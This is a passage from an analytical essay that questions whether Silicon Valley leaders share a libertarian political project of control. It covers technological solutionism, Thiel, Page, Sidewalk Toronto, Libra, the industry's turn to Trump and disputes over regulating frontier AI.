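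Another objection is that technical fixes often work. Pajot himself cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's software for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has brought major advances in research. Morozov's defenders can reply that biologists had already agreed on the question and could check the answers in a laboratory. Nobody's rights depended on a protein's shape, so AlphaFold's success is little evidence that technical fixes would work for obesity or crime.

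The contraceptive pill is a harder case for them. It entered a bitter moral dispute and left much of the responsibility with individual women, but it gave them a choice they might have waited decades for if social norms had had to change first. Unlike someone using the insurer's app, a woman who takes the pill sets the aim herself and can stop. A fix that serves the user's own aim can widen her choices even where the politics remain unsettled. The charge of solutionism is more convincing when an institution sets the aim and somebody else bears the burden.

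Pajot also argues that solutionist promises draw money away from proven technologies such as renewable energy, and political support away from remedies that address causes. This is plausible for Hyperloop, which he says absorbed public subsidies for over a decade without conclusive results. But it has to be shown case by case, because cancelling a bad project doesn't mean that anyone will fund a better one.

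### Cancer, tutoring and ten gigawatts

Technology leaders have made large promises of this kind for years. In 2014 Google's co-founder Larry Page said the company would probably save 100,000 lives the following year if it could mine health data. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *100 000 vies entre les mains de Google* put this at about 0.17 per cent of the world's annual deaths and called his method of calculation a mystery.

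Altman, who runs OpenAI, went further in a September 2025 blog post called "Abundant Intelligence". He wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth customised tutoring. He argued that if computing power were scarce, people would have to choose between the two, and that the industry should build more because nobody wants to make that choice.

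The promise about cancer is mostly not solutionist. Almost everyone wants a cure, and clinical trials can show whether a drug works, although governments and insurers would still have to decide who gets it. Tutoring is a much better example of solutionism, because people disagree about what schools are for and a tutoring program needs something to measure.

A 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed how much the choice of measure matters. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some with an AI chatbot. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without it, those students did 17 per cent worse than students who had never used one. A second version, designed to give hints and hold back answers, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm. Practice scores were the wrong target, and better engineering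 repaired most of the damage, but it can't determine whether a poor country should spend its next million on software or on teachers.

Altman deserves some credit for stating the choice openly, since solutionists usually leave it out. But building more doesn't remove the choice. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, and hospitals, schools and households could use that electricity too.

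## Do technology leaders share a libertarian political project?

According to the summary of his book, Vion-Dury believes that the people who run Silicon Valley want economic and social control of individuals. The summary doesn't explain why they would want it. Other writers on the industry point to three beliefs: libertarianism, anti-politics and transhumanism. None of these obviously calls for control, and libertarianism seems opposed to it.

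### How a belief in freedom can allow control

Libertarianism holds that individual liberty and property rights leave the state a minimal role or none. Libertarians usually define liberty as freedom from force or fraud against one's person or property. By that definition, a company can set very harsh terms without reducing anyone's liberty, as long as people are free to refuse them.

Suppose a firm buys land and builds a town on it. Every resident signs a contract that lets the firm film the streets, make the rules and evict anyone who breaks them. A strict libertarian would accept this, but would object if an elected council did the same to people who had signed nothing. Yet residents can vote out the council, whereas they can only escape the firm's rules by moving away, which is much harder for a couple with two local jobs and a child at school than for a lodger with few belongings.

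The French sociologist Olivier Alexandre, who spent years studying Silicon Valley, found a similar attitude there. In Le Monde's *Pour la Silicon Valley, «Trump est vu comme une opportunité»* (2025), he says Silicon Valley's libertarians disagree about many things, but that people there readily see the company as the basic political unit. They want outside bodies such as states, unions and small shareholders to influence the company as little as possible. This gives founders a great deal of freedom, and employees and users much less.

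Anti-politics is the wish to replace public disagreement and collective decision with markets, engineering or exit. In Telos' *The dark side of the Californian dream*, the Stanford historian Fred Turner traces its Californian form to the counterculture's New Communalists, tens of thousands of mostly white young Americans who set up rural communes between 1965 and 1972. Unlike the New Left, which formed parties and marched against the Vietnam War, they thought politics was the problem. They hoped that a shared state of mind, sought through LSD and loud rock music, would let them pursue the common good without formal debate. Early internet enthusiasts similarly hoped that networks would let civil society organise itself. Loveluck (2015), in *Internet, une société contre l'État*, calls the resulting philosophy "informational liberalism" and describes how its followers split over rival economic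 models.

Transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing, has had senior supporters at Google. Metzinger (2017), in *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, notes that the company employed the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in 1999 that technology would let humanity change the nature of mortality. Larry Page launched Calico, a company that works on extending life, in 2013. But wanting to live longer does not imply any view about who should govern. Taillandier, in *La Silicon Valley a-t-elle peur du genre ?*, finds that transhumanism can both support criticism of gender roles and reproduce the dominant ones.

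The lawyer Jean-Baptiste Soufron connects transhumanism to control more directly than any of these writers. Soufron (2018), in *Éthique et Big Data*, argues that Silicon Valley's leaders think people who need parliaments, courts and legal protection need improving. In their view, data would regulate people's dealings with one another, and social justice would follow automatically. If he is right, the leaders see no conflict between freeing people and managing them, but he doesn't quote any leader saying this. Without such evidence, profit is still the simplest explanation of why a founder would want private control, though libertarianism explains why he might see nothing wrong with it.

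### Thiel's escape and Page's safe places

Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and businesses. In April 2009 he published "The Education of a Libertarian" in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote. He thought libertarians could not win elections. Since 1920, he argued, the growth in the number of people on welfare and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction, because both groups were hard for libertarians to persuade. He proposed escaping from politics "in all its forms" to cyberspace, outer space or the sea. He also said he opposed the ideology that everyone's death is inevitable.

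All three beliefs appear in a single short essay by Thiel, who also spent money on them. Noema's *Chasing Utopia, Startup Style* describes how he provided the first funding for the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities beyond the reach of states. Its founder, Patri Friedman, had been a programmer at Google. Seasteading doesn't show a wish to control other people, since its aim is to move away from them. Palantir, which Thiel helped to found in 2003, is better evidence of control. It was already supplying governments with surveillance tools when he wrote in 2009 that he wanted to escape politics.

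A later attempt at escape, this time on land, is Próspera, a semi-autonomous city with few regulations on the Honduran island of Roatán. It dates from 2017, and according to Magzter's *Cyber Secessionists*, venture capital firms backed by Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen funded it. It has hosted Vitalia, a smaller settlement with the motto "We're here to make death optional." Honduras has repeatedly tried to close Próspera. In 2022, after the country's Congress repealed the law that allowed such zones, the developer claimed almost 11 billion dollars in compensation under a trade treaty, so a project meant to escape politics turned to an agreement between governments for protection. Hedoin argues more generally in *Techno-Libertarianism and the Paradox of Politics* that technology offers no escape from political power.

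Page's remarks at Google's 2013 developer conference, which appear in Hazlitt's *The Virtual Expatriates and Exurbanites of Silicon Valley*, are much milder. He complained that laws and regulations prevented technologists from doing many exciting and important things. He wanted "safe places", similar to the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert. Interested people could try out inventions there and learn their effects on society before anyone released them into the normal world.

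Page didn't criticise democracy, and the experiments he proposed resemble the trials on volunteers that drug companies must run before selling their products. His idea is anti-political in that technologists would apparently choose the experiments and judge the results. Unlike Thiel, who wanted to leave the state behind, Page wanted it to give him room to experiment. Both men disliked regulation, but so do many business owners in other industries, such as hotels and farming.

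Both statements predate Vion-Dury's book, but its summary mentions neither. Two ambitious company plans became public after the book came out, so they are tests of his thesis.

### A district in Toronto and a currency for two billion people

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a competition in October 2017 to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of their parent company, Alphabet, joked at the launch that Google's founders used to discuss what they could do if someone gave them a city and put them in charge. The public plans included timber towers, heated pavements and sensors to measure how people used the streets.

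In October 2019 the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, reported on an internal Sidewalk document from 2016 that went much further. It described a district where the company could levy property taxes, influence schools and policing, and offer more services to residents who shared more data. Sidewalk replied that the document came from early brainstorming and that most of its ideas were never meant for Toronto. Even so, it is the best evidence for Vion-Dury's claim of a political project, because people at a Silicon Valley company had written down, for their own use, a plan to take over powers that normally belong to a government.

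They never got those powers. Sidewalk asked in 2019 for a role in developing 190 acres, but Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge, limited it to the original 12. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued to stop the project, and local residents campaigned against it. Sidewalk withdrew in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. If that was the real reason, the company cared more about making money from the district than about governing it.

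Facebook announced its digital currency, Libra, in June 2019. An association in Geneva would manage it with partners such as Visa and Mastercard, and a reserve of ordinary currencies and government debt would support its value. Durand writes in *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille* that Facebook's more than two billion users would have had a cheap way to send money abroad, while Facebook would have earned fees, collected data on purchases and kept people on its platform for longer. Benoît Cœuré of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, said the underlying political question was the balance of power between governments and Big Tech.

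Facebook's business motives were obvious, but success would have given it political power whatever its motives. If two billion people had kept savings in Libra, the managers' decisions about the reserve could have affected the value of national currencies. But Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in October 2019 that Facebook would not take part in a launch anywhere until American regulators agreed. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard had left the association by then. Durand dates the final American refusal to 2021, and the association sold its assets early in 2022.

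The wider dispute continued after Libra was refused. In January 2025 President Trump ordered support for private digital assets and banned a central bank digital dollar, the kind of public alternative Cœuré had wanted. But a law on dollar-backed tokens that Trump signed that July stops listed companies outside finance from issuing their own unless three senior officials all agree.

### What founders believe

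Thiel and Page may not be typical. In 2017 the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of American technology companies. They compared their answers with those of political donors and the general public and published the results in 2019 as "Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites".

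Most of the entrepreneurs favoured redistribution, including higher taxes on the rich and universal health care. They were also liberal on social questions and supported free trade. Only about a quarter agreed that government should do nothing beyond defence and policing, which is close to a definition of libertarianism. On regulation, however, the entrepreneurs resembled Republicans. Most wanted it to be easier to dismiss workers and unions to have less influence.

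Soufron seems to have misread this research. He cites an unnamed Stanford study, probably this one, as evidence that Silicon Valley's leaders reject unions and redistribution through taxes. They do reject unions, but they don't reject redistribution through taxes.

The survey results fit libertarianism poorly, but the entrepreneurs shared a distinctive outlook. They wanted companies to operate freely and the state to redistribute some of the proceeds afterwards. They objected mainly to regulators and unions, which can tell a founder how to run her business, and less to taxes, which take some of her money. Such an outlook could help a company gain control over people. The researchers found a similar pattern among Stanford computer science students when they compared them with biology students, so owning a company can't be the whole explanation.

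A survey of 600 people can show what founders usually think, but not what the dozen richest of them think or do. It also predates much of the industry's quarrel with the Democrats. And respondents could support higher taxes in the questionnaire without having to pay them.

Alexandre studied Silicon Valley for seven years, two of them spent in the region, making more than 2,000 observations and conducting nearly 150 interviews. In CNRS Le Journal's *Silicon Valley, un sociologue au royaume de la tech*, he estimates that Silicon Valley has around 15,000 companies, most with fewer than ten employees, and that nine projects in ten fail. Libertarianism and transhumanism circulate there alongside other ideas such as longtermism, which concerns how to preserve humanity's potential over hundreds of years. Support for gay marriage and abortion rights is common, as is hostility to the welfare state.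 In *Jobs, Bezos, Musk et les autres*, a review of Alexandre's book, Abélès emphasises how fiercely these companies compete, including for engineers.

A political project wouldn't need all 15,000 competing companies, which would be hard to organise. Alexandre also says that the region presents itself as a meritocracy but works like an aristocracy, with about 3,000 people at the top. Abélès complains that the book relies too much on how developers and investors describe themselves, which might make their rivalry more visible than the power they share.

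Alexandre's warning about storytelling applies to every quotation from a technology leader. Founders, most of whom are likely to fail, tell stories to attract money and staff, and he had to learn not to take those stories literally. Promises of immortality are one example. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* describes an "economy of promises" in which investors hear that enough money will bring the end of disease and eternal youth. A founder who makes such promises may believe them, may be using them to raise money, or both.

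### The turn to Trump

At Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk sat near him. Trump boasted that they had all been with his predecessor and were now with him. Alexandre told Le Monde two months later that more technology billionaires had supported his opponent, Kamala Harris. Trump's supporters were more vocal and spent more. Musk alone spent over 250 million dollars, while Bill Gates reportedly gave Harris 50 million. Trump's share of the vote in San Francisco rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 16 per cent in 2024, and he got no more than 25 per cent in any of Silicon Valley's three counties.

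Alexandre separates Trump's supporters by motive. He puts Musk, Thiel and the investor David Sacks in the inner circle, and traces their ideas to a reactionary minority as old as Stanford University. Andreessen presents himself as a patriot. Alexandre sees Zuckerberg and Bezos as opportunists. Many supporters mainly wanted to stop Harris, because the Biden administration had proposed to tax unrealised capital gains, regulate cryptocurrencies strictly and impose social and environmental standards on venture capital.

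In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, the French journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet (2026) define "techno-fascism" as the meeting of authoritarian libertarianism with a fascistic use of state power. They argue that American libertarians were too few to win by themselves, so they allied with the right of the Republican Party in the 1980s and 1990s. The result was "paleolibertarianism", which combines free markets with a strict social hierarchy. One of its theorists, Hans-Hermann Hoppe, wanted libertarian communities to physically exclude communists, environmentalists and homosexuals.

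On this account, people who believe in a natural hierarchy may want to control those beneath them, a motive that ordinary libertarianism lacks. Hadjadji says techno-fascists would abolish the state's system of redistribution but keep its repressive functions, which companies would automate and run. Hadjadji and Tesquet's main example is Palantir, because its software helps the American immigration agency ICE identify targets. Police dependence on Palantir's software also gives the company real power over part of the state. Tesquet describes how a police force that ends its contract keeps its data but loses the means to make sense of them, as happened in a dispute with the New York police.

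But Hadjadji and Tesquet say that Trump's allies are united by a list of enemies, which includes democratic institutions and international law. They don't claim that these allies have a common programme. In an interview quoted in New Savanna's *When tech CEOs are like grumpy ducklings* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell also points to common enemies, along with some common interests. Hadjadji adds that ideology partly conceals business interests. Thiel promotes companies he has invested in, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft want a share of military spending.

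In *How Tech Libertarians Fell in Love with US Government*, Slobodian (2024) argues that leading techno-libertarians oppose the state only when it isn't making them richer. His example is the investor Balaji Srinivasan, whose years of anti-government statements vanished when Trump's first administration considered him to run the Food and Drug Administration. Such people use libertarian arguments more to bargain with the state than to express a belief.

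Musk's time in government is harder to explain as mere bargaining. Durand points out that Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked a Biden order that made developers of risky AI systems share safety test results with the government. The same day, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency under Musk, with access to unclassified data from every federal agency and a role in hiring civil servants loyal to the president. Durand concludes that technology companies were escaping public supervision while taking control of the administration. That is very close to the project Vion-Dury describes, but Musk left government at the end of May 2025 and was quarrelling publicly with Trump within days.

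Jean-Louis Missika, who interviewed Hadjadji and Tesquet, suggested in January 2026 that most technology leaders would adapt if the Democrats won the midterm elections. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November ("The 2026 Midterms and AI", by the law firm WilmerHale, November 2026). They don't take control until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

### Leaders who ask for regulation

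Some leaders were asking for more government before the election. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei then proposed a law that would require far more of the companies building the most advanced systems than Biden's order had. These companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

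A libertarian could hardly support this plan, which is also far from the dislike of regulation that Broockman and his colleagues found. Sacks, who advises Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for instance by keeping out competitors. If testing a model costs 20 million dollars, a company with annual revenue of 20 billion can easily afford it, but a start-up that has raised 15 million can't. Amodei's law would exempt the start-up only until it tried to catch up with the leaders, so it would face the full cost just as it became a threat to them.

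The charge is therefore plausible, but that doesn't prove a motive. The waiting period would also slow Anthropic, and Amodei announced in the same essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He may sincerely fear the technology and also benefit from the rules. Sacks's background is in investment, and investors in young companies have good reason to oppose rules that protect established ones.

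Musk, Sacks and Thiel all worked at PayPal, and Alexandre places all three in the same reactionary tradition. If any group in Silicon Valley shares a political project, it should include them. Yet Musk supported the call for a slowdown, and Sacks attacked the plan that followed it. At least on AI, their disagreement suggests rival interests more than a shared doctrine. The dispute does little for the loan applicant, though, because it is about how fast companies should build the most powerful systems, and neither side has proposed to stop banks from scoring her.
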